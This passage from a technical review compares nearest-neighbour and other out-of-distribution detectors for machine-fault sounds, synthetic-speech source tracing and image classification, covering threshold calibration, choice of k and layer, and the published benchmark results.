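Averaging dilutes a brief event more in a longer recording. A one-second fault fills a tenth of a ten-second clip but only a sixtieth of a minute-long one. Length also changes the results for normal recordings, since averages vary more between short clips and the maximum tends to be higher in long clips, which have more frames. A reference set of one-second clips is therefore a poor match for ten-second inputs, even if the sounds are the same.

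There is little direct evidence on how much recording length matters. The DCASE recordings last between 6 and 18 seconds, and the pooling comparisons did not vary length on its own. Saengthong and Shinozaki cut or padded every recording to ten seconds. If a six-second clip is padded with silence to that length, 40% of the result is silent, which pulls the average towards the embedding of a silent recording. This does little harm if the reference clips have the same padding.

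The choice of layer is similarly unsettled. In a transformer such as BEATs, each layer mixes information from different parts of the recording, so a click may have influenced neighbouring frames by the last layer. Saengthong and Shinozaki used the last layer when they left BEATs unchanged. After fine-tuning it on machine sounds, they switched to layer 6 for the 2023 data and layer 8 for the 2024 data, because fine-tuned BEATs had done worse than the original on those datasets. Barusco and colleagues combined three layers of a convolutional network, following advice from image research that a mixture captures both fine and coarse patterns, but did not compare this combination with other choices.

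## How can a detector be tuned without examples of unfamiliar sounds?

A nearest-neighbour detector's threshold can be set using only familiar recordings, and Bukhsh and Saeed count this as an advantage of the method. However, the threshold only fixes how many familiar sounds the detector flags. The number of unfamiliar sounds it misses at that threshold depends on $k$, the encoder and the pooling method. Familiar recordings alone are of little help in choosing these, because the choice requires some estimate of how unfamiliar sounds will score.

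### Setting the threshold

If the reference clips also set the threshold, each clip's search must exclude the clip itself. Otherwise, with $k = 1$, the threshold is zero and the detector flags every new sound. With $k = 5$, the mistake is harder to notice. The fifth-nearest entry is then the fourth-nearest other clip, so the threshold is slightly too low and false alarms exceed 5%. Two clips cut from the same recording cause a similar problem, so they should both go into the reference set or both stay out of it.

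Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a standard remedy. The operator sets aside $n$ familiar clips, the calibration set, which play no part in training the encoder or in the reference set. A new clip with k-NN distance $r$ then gets a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration clips with distance} \geq r}{n + 1}$$

A detector that flags every clip with $p \leq 0.05$ will wrongly flag a familiar clip at most 5% of the time, whatever the encoder or $k$. This guarantee requires that the new clip could just as well have been one of the calibration clips, a requirement that a new microphone or a noisier room would violate.

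With $n$ calibration clips, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For ten clips that is 9%, so a 5% rule could never flag anything; it needs at least 19 clips. If recordings are that scarce, the operator can measure each clip's distance to all the others instead of setting any aside. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) develops this idea for detectors in general. It takes little compute for nearest neighbours with a ready-made encoder, because nothing needs retraining, but the exact 5% guarantee no longer holds.

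Even with a proper calibration set, the 5% is an average over all the sets that the operator might have drawn. A particular set gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too lenient. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact distribution. If the threshold is the $m$-th smallest of $n$ calibration distances, the share of familiar clips that it accepts follows a Beta($m$, $n - m + 1$) distribution. For a 95% target, $m$ is $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. The false-alarm rate then has these ranges:

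| Calibration clips | Middle 95% of false-alarm rates |
|---|---|
| 19 | 0.1% to 17.6% |
| 99 | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% |

With 19 clips, the threshold is the largest distance, and about one such threshold in seven will flag more than 10% of familiar sounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate as $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)}$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $n$ is the number of clips, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many clips. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 clips as a rough guideline.

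An operator who cares more about the share of alarms that are false can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software. The operator first chooses $q$, the average share of alarms that may be false. For a batch of $M$ clips, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest p-value is at most $jq/M$, and flags the $j$ clips with the smallest p-values. It needs a lot of calibration data when unfamiliar sounds are rare. If 100 of 10,000 clips are unfamiliar and $q$ is 10%, those 100 clips need p-values of about 0.1% or lower, which requires at least 999 calibration clips even if the detector ranks all 100 at the top.

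Thresholds are particularly hard to set for machine sounds, because one that accepts 95% of the 1,000 reference clips may still reject all ten from the target condition. In *F1-EV Score*, Wilkinghoff and Imoto (2023) used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to evaluate the thresholds that teams submitted to the 2023 DCASE challenge. The F1 score's correlation with AUROC was only 0.50, and many systems had an F1 of about two thirds although their AUROCs ranged from 40% to 90%. Wilkinghoff and Imoto attribute this to thresholds that suited one condition and failed in the other. If half the clips in a test set come from faulty machines, flagging every clip would also give an F1 of two thirds.

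### Choosing k with artificial outliers

Sun and colleagues chose $k$ from their ten candidate values with a validation method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The method makes its own unfamiliar images, mostly by damaging familiar ones:

- uniform random noise
- the average of two familiar images, either arithmetic or geometric
- a familiar image cut into 16 patches and reassembled in random order
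- a familiar image with speckle noise
- a familiar image with its colour channels shifted and reordered, or inverted

The user then picks the $k$ that best separates these from real familiar images. On ImageNet this gave $k = 1{,}000$, which was also the best value on the actual OOD test sets.

Some of these tricks carry over to audio more easily than others. White noise is easy to make, and cutting a clip into pieces and shuffling them resembles the patch puzzle. But averaging two coughs produces roughly what a microphone records when two people cough at once, and a cough counter should probably accept that. Inverting colours has no obvious equivalent, because turning a waveform upside down leaves its spectrogram unchanged.

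The choice of stand-in can matter a great deal. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds for tuning several image detectors, including k-NN: noise images, familiar images with tiny changes designed to mislead the network, and images from held-out classes. For the last kind, they retrained the network without some of its classes, treated those classes as unfamiliar, and repeated this with other randomly chosen classes. They then applied the best settings to the original network.

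For k-NN on CIFAR-10, tuning on noise, held-out classes or the real OOD images supplied by the OpenOOD benchmark gave AUROCs within 0.1 points of each other on every test set. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, tuning on noise gave an average AUROC of 71.4% over five test sets, compared with 82.6% for either held-out classes or the real OOD images. Noise is so unlike any photograph that many values of $k$ may detect it perfectly, in which case it cannot help choose between them.

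Holding out classes seems the most natural choice for a sound classifier. Somebody building the cough counter could train six extra networks, each without one of the six vocal sounds, and pick the $k$ with the best average AUROC on the missing sound. This requires extra training, and Mondal and colleagues tested the method only on images. It also does not help with detecting a faulty machine, where there may be no classes to hold out.

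### A lower bound on AUROC

Wilkinghoff and Tan therefore looked for a way to compare detectors of machine faults without any retraining. They start from a bound that uses only the means and variances of the scores, where a clip's score is the logarithm of its nearest-neighbour distance. Let $\Delta$ be the score of a random faulty clip minus that of a random normal clip, and let $\Delta$ have mean $\mu > 0$ and variance $\sigma^2$. AUROC is the probability that $\Delta$ is positive, so an upper bound on the probability that $\Delta \le 0$ gives a lower bound on AUROC.

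For any $t \geq 0$, if $\Delta \leq 0$ then $(\mu - \Delta + t)^2$ is at least $(\mu + t)^2$. A quantity that is never negative can reach a given level no more often than its mean divided by that level, so

$$P(\Delta \leq 0) \leq \frac{E\left[(\mu - \Delta + t)^2\right]}{(\mu + t)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 + t^2}{(\mu + t)^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sigma^2/\mu$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$. This is Cantelli's inequality. The two clips are independent, so $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the two score variances, and

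$$\text{AUROC} \geq \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \text{Var}(S_{\text{normal}}) + \text{Var}(S_{\text{faulty}})}$$

With a mean gap of 1 and variances of 0.25, the bound is $1/1.5$, or 67%. If both scores were Gaussian, the AUROC would be 92%. The bound is lower because it has to hold for every distribution with the same means and variances. If the difference between the scores fell just below 0 a third of the time and equalled 1.5 otherwise, its mean and variance would be almost the same, but the AUROC would be 67%. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of AUROC, but it can still be useful for ranking systems.

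The bound depends on three quantities, and normal recordings provide only one of them, the variance of the normal scores. A lower variance raises the bound if the other two quantities stay the same, but they differ between encoders, whose scores vary on different scales. Wilkinghoff and Tan estimate the other two using pseudo-anomalies, which are artificial embeddings that stand in for faults. The result no longer guarantees anything about real faults, so it is useful only if it ranks systems well.

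### The test on 208 systems

Wilkinghoff and Tan compared their 208 systems, each combining an encoder with a pooling method, on 174 tasks from the DCASE data of 2022 to 2025, 84 with development machines and 90 with final-test machines. For each task, a selection rule picked one system. The rule's regret is the AUROC of the best system minus that of the system it picked. If the best system reaches 75% and the rule picks one with 70%, the regret is 5 points.

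This table gives the average regret in points, over raw distances and distances with local density normalisation:

| Selection rule | All tasks | Final-test machines |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.93 | 8.00 |
| Lowest variance of normal scores | 5.53 | 5.25 |
| Bound, Gaussian noise as pseudo-anomalies | 5.36 | 5.45 |
| Bound, shuffled features | 4.97 | 4.42 |
| Best system on labelled development data | 4.35 | 4.64 |
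| AUROC on a mixture of pseudo-anomalies | 4.28 | 3.96 |
| Bound, stitched recordings | 8.62 | 8.22 |

Choosing by the variance of normal scores removes about 30% of the regret of a random choice. Choosing with the best pseudo-anomalies, the mixture, removes 46%, about as much as choosing with labelled faults. The labelled faults have an unfair advantage in the first column, because the development machines supply both the labels and nearly half of the tasks. On the final-test machines, choosing with labelled faults does slightly worse than choosing with the mixture. But the mixture is the best of 18 combinations of pseudo-anomaly and selection rule, so some of its small lead may be luck.

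The mixture combines shuffled features with normal recordings of other machine types, other operating conditions and the other domain, so it needs labels for machine type, operating condition and domain, but not for faults. Shuffled features need no labels. The method takes each number in the embedding from a normal clip, choosing the clip at random and separately for each number. If the normal embeddings are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), shuffling can produce (1, −1), a new combination of values that occur in normal clips. With hundreds of features, shuffling will almost never reproduce a real clip's embedding.

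Shuffled features with local density normalisation beat the labelled choice by 1.09 points on the final-test machines (95% interval 0.05 to 2.09). With raw distances, they did slightly worse than the labelled choice. Wilkinghoff and Tan recommend shuffled features as the default, which seems reasonable for someone who has no labels.

Two other ways of constructing pseudo-anomalies led to slightly worse choices than picking at random. One stitches together pieces of different normal recordings before pooling, and the other swaps single elements between their embedding sequences. With density normalisation, these pseudo-anomalies scored no higher on average than normal clips in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, probably because pooling a mixture of two normal recordings gives a point between them, which can look more typical than either.

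Gaussian noise has the opposite problem of being so far from the normal clips that nearly every system separates the two perfectly. Ranking systems by their AUROC on this noise gave a regret of 7.89 points, almost the same as choosing at random. Ranking them by the bound gave a lower regret of 5.36, because the bound still differs between systems whose AUROC is 100%.

Even the good rules are far from reliable, putting two random systems in the right order at most 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed to predict for which systems and machines density normalisation would help, and using it everywhere worked at least as well as following the rules. Every system used the single nearest neighbour, so the experiment does not test whether the bound can be used to choose $k$. All 174 tasks involve machine sounds, so it is unknown whether shuffled features would resemble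 a word like "stop" closely enough to tune a classifier of coughs.

### Combining systems instead of choosing one

Averaging the scores of all 208 systems avoids having to choose among them. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026) tested this on the same machine data in *Anomaly-Free Self-Optimization via AUC Bounds* and also used the bound to improve the average. Their method starts with equal weights and adjusts them step by step to raise the bound on shuffled features. This is possible because means and variances change smoothly with the weights, whereas an AUROC computed from a finite set of clips changes in jumps.

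With density normalisation, the system with the best labelled development results had a mean official DCASE score of 63.9% on the final-test machines, compared with 64.6% for the plain average and 65.6% for the weighted average. With raw distances, the system chosen using labels scored 60.4%, the plain average 58.7% and the weighted average 60.6%. A plain average with density normalisation can therefore match tuning on labelled faults, but it requires running four encoders on every recording instead of one.

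## Does the method recognise unfamiliar speech, including speech from unknown synthesisers?

Nearest-neighbour distances can detect speech from unknown synthesisers, but their performance depends heavily on the test, with an AUROC of 97% on one dataset and about 80% on another. A classifier's confidence did better when researchers compared the two on the same network or the same embeddings. Researchers have hardly tested the method for speech recognisers, emotion recognition, voice assistants or audio language models.

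Most of the evidence comes from source tracing, the task of naming the system that generated a piece of synthetic speech. If a bank receives a call in a cloned voice, a fake-speech detector can establish that the voice is synthetic, but an investigator also wants to know which product made it. That product may be too new to be in the training data, so source tracing also has to flag speech from unknown systems. A "familiar" clip here is usually a fake from a known system, and several of the studies leave out genuine speech.

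### One search for both steps

A single nearest-neighbour search can both name the system that produced a clip and detect clips from unknown systems. The reference set stores each embedding with the name of its system. If the average distance from a clip to its $k$ nearest neighbours exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the clip as coming from an unknown system. Otherwise it names the most common system among those neighbours.

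Suppose $k = 5$ and the threshold is 0.20. One clip has neighbours at distances of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, four of them from system A and one from system B. The average is 0.12, so the detector accepts the clip and attributes it to A. Another clip has five neighbours at around 0.31, all from A. A is the most similar known system, but the detector flags the clip because the average distance is above the threshold.

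*Detecting Unknown Speech Spoofing Algorithms with Nearest Neighbors* (2023) describes an early version of this idea, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues used to win a source-tracing challenge. They trained five networks to recognise genuine speech and six synthesis methods. The test data also contained fakes from a seventh method. To detect these, they measured the cosine distance from each clip to its 200th nearest neighbour, and set the threshold from the distances within each training class. This raised the F1 score of every network by between 3 and 9 points. The best network's score rose from 77.13% to 85.78%, and a weighted combination of all five reached 89.63%, compared with 83.12% for the challenge's runner-up.

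Some of that gain was almost guaranteed, because without the detector the networks could not label a clip "unknown" and so got every clip from the seventh method wrong. Lu and colleagues did not try another detector on the same networks, so their results don't show whether nearest neighbours were a particularly good choice. Adding noise to the training data made a bigger difference than the detector did, raising one network's score from 64.89% to 76.75%.

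### TADA

*TADA* (Stan, Combei and colleagues, 2025) uses no trained classifier. Its encoder is w2v-bert-2.0, a self-supervised speech model with 600 million parameters. It uses this model only up to the fourth layer, which takes 121 million parameters, and averages the embeddings over time. The detector uses Euclidean distance and $k = 21$.

The data were 741,000 fake clips from 243 checkpoints in five datasets. (A checkpoint is one trained copy of a system, so copies of the same design with different weights count separately.) TADA identified the right checkpoint with an F1 of 0.93, but this required a large reference set of 80% of the clips, whose embeddings take up about 2.4 gigabytes. The F1 fell to 0.76 with 50 reference clips per checkpoint and to 0.59 with ten. Still, an investigator who obtains ten clips from a new system can add it immediately, without training anything.

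To test rejection, Stan and colleagues hid four checkpoints from each dataset, 20 in all. They used ten to set the threshold, at the point where the two error rates were equal, and the other ten for the test. The F1 was 0.84. It rose to 0.88 with $k = 1$, but they advise against relying on one neighbour because its label may be wrong. Unlike the 95% rule, this way of setting the threshold requires examples of unfamiliar speech.

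With $k = 21$, the F1 was 0.86 for hidden checkpoints from ASVspoof 2019 but 0.58 for those from ASVspoof 2021. The 2021 clips came from two voice-conversion challenges in which many teams submitted similar systems, and most teams entered the same system for both tasks of a challenge. A hidden checkpoint from 2021 may therefore have been nearly identical to one in the reference set.

### What the neighbours have in common

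Two clips can be neighbours because they share a synthesiser, a voice, a sentence or a dataset. In TADA, a clip's neighbours almost never came from a different dataset. Differences between the systems might explain this, but they less easily explain the results of another test. Six synthesiser designs appeared in three of the datasets, and Stan and colleagues tried to identify the design instead of the checkpoint. The F1 was 0.99 with references from all three datasets, but 0.30 with references from one dataset and test clips from the other two. The features apparently captured much that was specific to a dataset, as might also have happened in Bukhsh and Saeed's keyword tests.

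The speaker's voice also affects detection. Klein, Tak and Khoury (2025), in *Open-Set Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems*, trained a network on 24 synthesiser designs and tested it on 43 unseen ones. They used softmax energy as the score, not neighbour distances. Softmax energy applies the energy formula to the classifier's probabilities instead of its logits. When their best set-up accepted 95% of familiar clips, it accepted 8.3% of unfamiliar ones. But it accepted 48.5% of the clips from unseen systems that used voices from the training data, compared with 1.7% of the other unfamiliar clips, so much of its success seems to come from detecting new voices.

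None of the nearest-neighbour studies splits its results this way. TADA's embeddings also carry information about the speaker, so the same weakness is likely. But they contain other information too. Stan and colleagues selected 20 systems because all were trained on the same woman's recordings, and TADA still identified the right one with an F1 of 0.74.

Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the Strengths and Weaknesses of SSL Models*, followed this up in March 2026 with a much cleaner experiment. They trained four text-to-speech designs on that woman's voice and had each generate the same 600 sentences. They then changed one thing at a time between the reference clips and the test clips, using $k = 56$ and two encoders. One of the changes was to the vocoder, the part of a synthesiser that turns a predicted spectrogram into a waveform. These are the F1 scores for naming the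 design, where guessing would score about 0.25:

| Difference between reference and test clips | wav2vec2-xls-r-2b | w2v-bert-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences only | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Other checkpoints of the same design | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| A vocoder from another design | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuning on a new voice | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The first row is good evidence that the embeddings contain traces of the synthesiser itself, because voice and text could not help identify it. When the three designs with a separate vocoder all used the same one, the scores fell only to 0.94, so these traces do not all come from the vocoder. The features were much worse at telling apart checkpoints of the same design. The F1 for identifying the exact checkpoint among 40, ten from each of the four designs, was about 0.5, compared with 0.025 for guessing.

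The last two rows matter more to an investigator, since fine-tuning is one way to clone a voice. Fine-tuning on only 500 recordings of the new speaker made a known system hard to recognise. Adding nine more checkpoints with the original voice to the reference set did not help, but adding clips from the fine-tuned systems raised the F1 to 0.99. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues tested only naming, so it is unknown how often a detector would flag these modified systems as unfamiliar. It is also debatable whether it should flag them, since someone looking for the company behind a fake would want a fine-tuned copy of its product to count as known.

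### Comparisons with other scores

*Neural Codec Source Tracing* makes the most direct comparison, testing five scores on one network. A neural codec compresses speech into a sequence of tokens and rebuilds the waveform from them. Many language models that produce speech use one as their last stage. The dataset includes genuine recordings passed through eleven codecs. The network learned to recognise genuine speech and six of the codecs, and the other five served as OOD data. All the classes start from the same collections of recordings, so the detector could not succeed in the main tests by recognising new voices or rooms.

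Averaged over five tests, the FPR95 was 9.72% for MSP, 9.76% for energy, 11.36% for the score that combines features and logits, 17.75% for nearest neighbours and 25.94% for the Mahalanobis distance. Nearest neighbours did worse than MSP in all five tests. The largest gap was for an unknown codec at a lower token rate, where nearest neighbours accepted 35.15% of the fakes and MSP accepted 18.01%. The researchers observed that the network was extremely confident on familiar clips, so its lower confidence on unfamiliar ones made them stand out.

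The network often attributed genuine speech from new sources to a codec. Its F1 scores on three other collections of genuine recordings were 5%, 17% and 77%. The OOD tests did not include these recordings. A detector might well flag many of them as unfamiliar, which would be correct in a sense but of little use to someone who takes "unfamiliar" to mean "from an unknown synthesiser".

Nearest neighbours did better in a test by Pizarro, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, in an updated version of *Lightweight Detection and Model Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Residual Statistical Fingerprints* (first released in 2024). On ASVspoof 2019, with six known and six unknown systems, TADA, used as a baseline, had an AUROC of 97%, compared with 79% to 93% for the confidence of four trained classifiers. Their own method reached 98%. It averages a clip's spectrum over time, subtracts the spectrum of a filtered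 copy, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the result to the average for each known system. But in a related task, recognising clips from one particular system, MP3 compression lowered this method's AUROC on the same dataset from 99% to 64%, until they included compressed clips in the reference data. They did not report how compression affects TADA.

In June 2026, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, reported much worse results for nearest neighbours. They used the same encoder and layer as TADA on 140 synthesisers in 51 languages, and hid 20 of the systems. Their own method adds one trained linear layer $\phi$ and a learned anchor $p_c$ for each known system $c$. Training pulls the clips of each system towards its anchor and pushes other clips away. One of their scores for an embedding $a$ is the cosine distance to the closest anchor:

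$$1 - \max_c \, \langle \phi(a), p_c \rangle$$

They ran one experiment with every version of a synthesiser as a separate class and another with versions of the same design merged. The table gives the AUROC in percent for this study and the previous two:

| Test | k-NN | Classifier's confidence | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, 6 known systems | 97 | 79 to 93 | 98 |
| Neural codecs, average of five tests | 95.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
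| 51 languages, 120 known systems | 82.1 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| 51 languages, 110 known designs | 78.5 | 97.1 | 99.4 |

In the first row, nearest neighbours used a large pre-trained encoder, while the classifiers were smaller networks trained on six systems. In the other three rows, both scores use the same network or embeddings, and nearest neighbours do worse each time. The gap in the last two rows is probably large because the raw embeddings also vary with language, speaker and sentence. A plain distance includes all of this variation, whereas a classifier learns to ignore whatever does not help tell the systems apart.

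Neamtu and colleagues did not report a nearest-neighbour search on the output of their trained layer, so most of the improvement may come from the layer and little from the anchors. Merging versions cannot explain why nearest neighbours did worse in the last row, because nearest-neighbour distances ignore labels. The choice of unknown systems or reference clips probably changed, and with only ten unknown systems in each test, such a change can easily move the result by a few points.

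Neamtu and colleagues set the threshold to flag 95% of the clips from ten hidden systems, then tested on ten others. Their FPR95 is apparently the share of familiar clips that the detector wrongly flags. It was 54.63% and 66.90% for nearest neighbours in the two experiments, and 9.59% and 2.04% for the anchors, with the best of three scores each time. They also tested their method on the dataset that Klein and colleagues had used. Their 3.36% there and the earlier 8.3% measure different mistakes, because Klein and colleagues counted unfamiliar clips that the detector accepted, but Neamtu and colleagues present the difference as a 60% reduction. The threshold also depends on the ten calibration systems being similar to future ones, which nobody can check in advance.

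Some unknown synthesisers are very close to known ones. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) compares pieces of a spectrogram with a few stored pieces from each of 44 known synthesiser families. Its better model had an AUROC of 89.84% on 11 new families. With a threshold set on validation data, this model rejected 94.2% of the clips from one new family but only 2.4% of those from another, Veena. It attributed 99.7% of Veena's clips to a single known system, Orpheus. Both are built on the same language model, Llama 3B, so the mistake does point to a related system. The gap between the scores of the best and second-best families was better for detecting new families than the similarity to the closest stored piece. This gap is small when a clip weakly resembles several families, but large when it strongly resembles one, as Veena's clips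 do.

### Warning that a fake-speech detector is out of its depth

A detector that only separates genuine from fake speech may become less accurate on unfamiliar recordings without anyone noticing. In October 2026, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues proposed a monitor for this in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*. Instead of nearest-neighbour distances, it uses the Mahalanobis distances from a clip's embedding to the mean of the genuine training speech and to the mean of the fake training speech. Each distance has its own threshold, which 95% of the corresponding training clips fall within.

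If a clip is within only one threshold, the monitor accepts the detector's decision. It raises an alert if the clip is outside both thresholds (unfamiliar) or inside both (ambiguous), and a person can then review the clip. Before computing the distances, the method blends each covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, at a weight of 0.9, so that directions in which the training data barely vary don't dominate the distance.

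Prokeš and colleagues tested four detectors, two trained on ASVspoof 2019 and two on ASVspoof 5. In-the-Wild is a more realistic collection that none of them had trained on. These are the shares of clips that raised an alert, in percent:

| Training data | Network | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | AASIST | 17.9 | 23.2 | 75.5 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | MHFA | 21.0 | 20.3 | 58.3 |
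| ASVspoof 5 | AASIST | 99.7 | 78.0 | 90.7 |
| ASVspoof 5 | MHFA | 95.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

The monitor is good at preventing the most dangerous mistake, which is accepting a fake as genuine without an alert. The AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 32.28% of the fakes in that benchmark's test data, but only 0.02% of the fakes got through without an alert. Alerts on a random 78% of the clips would have let about 7% through. In every combination of detector and dataset, fewer than 1% of the fakes got through.

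The method requires a lot of manual review, even on the detector's own benchmark, with alert rates of 18% to 21% for ASVspoof 2019 and 78% to 81% for ASVspoof 5. The thresholds come from the network's training clips, while the test clips have new speakers and synthesisers and, in ASVspoof 5, very varied audio compression. Both genuine and fake speech drifted away from the training data. Prokeš and colleagues describe the 95% rule as a cautious starting point that users should adjust.

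The alert rate, which is meant to rise when a detector no longer suits its input, did not always do so. For the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, the equal error rate rose from 1.37% on its own benchmark to 17.47% on ASVspoof 5, while the alert rate fell slightly. Prokeš and colleagues did not test whether nearest neighbours would have given a better warning.

### Other speech and audio models

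There is little evidence outside source tracing and keywords. There seems to be no published test of whether nearest-neighbour distances can predict which recordings a speech recogniser will get wrong. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (2026) uses embeddings from the speech recogniser Whisper, but to detect fake speech in Indian languages. Detectors trained on one synthesiser caught more fakes from another when the two synthesisers' average embeddings were close together. This is consistent with distance indicating unfamiliarity, but the result comes from only a handful of synthesisers.

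*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats mispronounced sounds as OOD. It uses a speech generator that turns random noise into speech in small steps and can also be used to compute how probable a given piece of speech is. Mispronounced sounds could get high probabilities, so low probability alone was an unreliable sign of an error. Measures of how the generator's steps behave around the sound worked better. The paper did not use distances to neighbours.

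Researchers have built emotion recognition systems that reject emotions missing from the training data, but apparently not with nearest neighbours. Work on assistants mostly starts from text. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), for example, uses embeddings of the words to flag requests that a chatbot was not designed for. A voice assistant could apply this method after transcription, but it would not detect an unusual sound that the recogniser had transcribed as a plausible sentence.

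For audio language models, which answer questions about recordings in free text, the closest work is on detecting when a model mentions a sound that is not in the recording. *From Attention to Semantics* (November 2026) tests ways to do this for three such models. It compares its own method with scores based on the model's uncertainty and attention, but not with neighbour distances. Unfamiliar input is only one possible cause of these errors. If a model reports a dog in an ordinary recording of traffic, the recording may be close to many training examples, and a distance-based detector would then accept it.

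## When do other detectors do better, and what can distances miss?

On images, a Gaussian detector that scales its features to length 1 now usually beats nearest neighbours, though the best detector depends on the encoder. Fewer studies have compared detectors on sound, and in two that did, the classifier's plain confidence beat both Gaussian and nearest-neighbour distances. None of these detectors can recognise a sound as new if the encoder doesn't capture what makes it new.

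### The original case against Gaussian models

When Sun and colleagues introduced deep nearest neighbours for images in 2022, the main alternative was the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis. On ImageNet with contrastive training, nearest neighbours had 38.47%, compared with 63.24% for SSD+, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to contrastively trained features. Sun and colleagues attribute the wider gap on ImageNet to its many classes and more complex data, which make the Mahalanobis distance's Gaussian assumption less plausible.

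The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. For CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on three of the five OOD datasets. On pictures of house numbers, for example, its FPR95 was 9.24%, compared with 27.97% for nearest neighbours. Its average was worse because it accepted 67.73% and 83.50% of the images in two collections of scenes.

Nearest neighbours have the same problem when the comparison is with energy. These are the FPR95 values for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, in percent:

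| OOD images | Nearest neighbours | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 59.77 | 55.72 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 68.88 | 59.26 |
| Places | 78.15 | 64.92 |
| Textures | 10.90 | 53.72 |
| Average | 54.68 | 58.41 |

Nearest neighbours win the average only because of textures. Without them, the averages would be 68.9% for nearest neighbours and 60.0% for energy. Energy also has the higher average AUROC even with textures included, at 86.17% to 84.37%. Anyone who expected mostly unfamiliar places should have picked energy. (The three single-word datasets had a similar influence on the average in the first audio tests.)

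### Scaling helps the Gaussian method too

In 2025, Müller and Hein responded by scaling the embeddings to length 1 for the Mahalanobis distance as well. Their detector, Mahalanobis++, scales the training embeddings before estimating the class means and the shared covariance matrix, and also scales the embedding of each new input.

An example with two features shows why this can help. Suppose the embeddings of coughs point east and those of laughter point north. In both classes the average length is 20, with a standard deviation of 5 in length and 1 sideways. The shared covariance matrix averages the covariances of the two classes, which gives a variance of (25 + 1)/2 = 13 in each direction. An unfamiliar sound 5 units to the side of the average cough is five of the coughs' sideways standard deviations away, but its Mahalanobis distance is only $5/\sqrt{13} \approx 1.4$, the same as for a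 typical cough. Scaling removes the variation in length, which raises the unfamiliar sound's distance to about 6 and leaves a typical cough's at 1.4.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares these detectors on five image classifiers. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets for ImageNet and six for the two CIFAR collections. Swin-B and ViT-B are transformers, and the two ResNets are convolutional networks.

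| Training data and encoder | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 61.38 | 83.86 | 45.11 | 64.31 | 68.14 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 60.41 | 56.31 | 48.26 | 76.14 | 65.66 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 67.43 | 48.42 | 48.90 | 70.27 | 65.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.73 | 66.50 | 49.64 | 39.78 | 51.34 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.69 | 90.68 | 70.33 | 78.26 | 79.93 |

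Mahalanobis++ beats nearest neighbours in four of the five rows, by 8 to 19 points. Scaling nearly halves the Gaussian method's error rate on ResNet-50 but makes little difference on ViT-B. Energy is the best of the five detectors on CIFAR-10 and the worst on both transformers. Although energy had a lower FPR95 than nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had the highest AUROC of the 17 detectors in the study, 91.81%.

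The comparison may slightly understate how well nearest neighbours perform, because Kim and Yoon kept only a random 1% of the training images as the reference set. That barely hurts detection on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it leaves only about five images per class.

Kim and Yoon's own detector adds a term to Mahalanobis++ that rates an image as more familiar when its distances to the class means vary more. A familiar image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary more than those of an unfamiliar image. Adding the term lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 47.42% to 44.74%. The variance alone was nearly useless, with an FPR95 of 88.90%.

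Mahalanobis++ also did better in a broader test. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, applied both methods to 38 image encoders on four benchmarks. On near-OOD images, the average FPR95 was 51.9% for nearest neighbours and 42.9% for Mahalanobis++. On far-OOD images, it was 29.2% and 24.8% respectively.

### The ranking depends on the encoder

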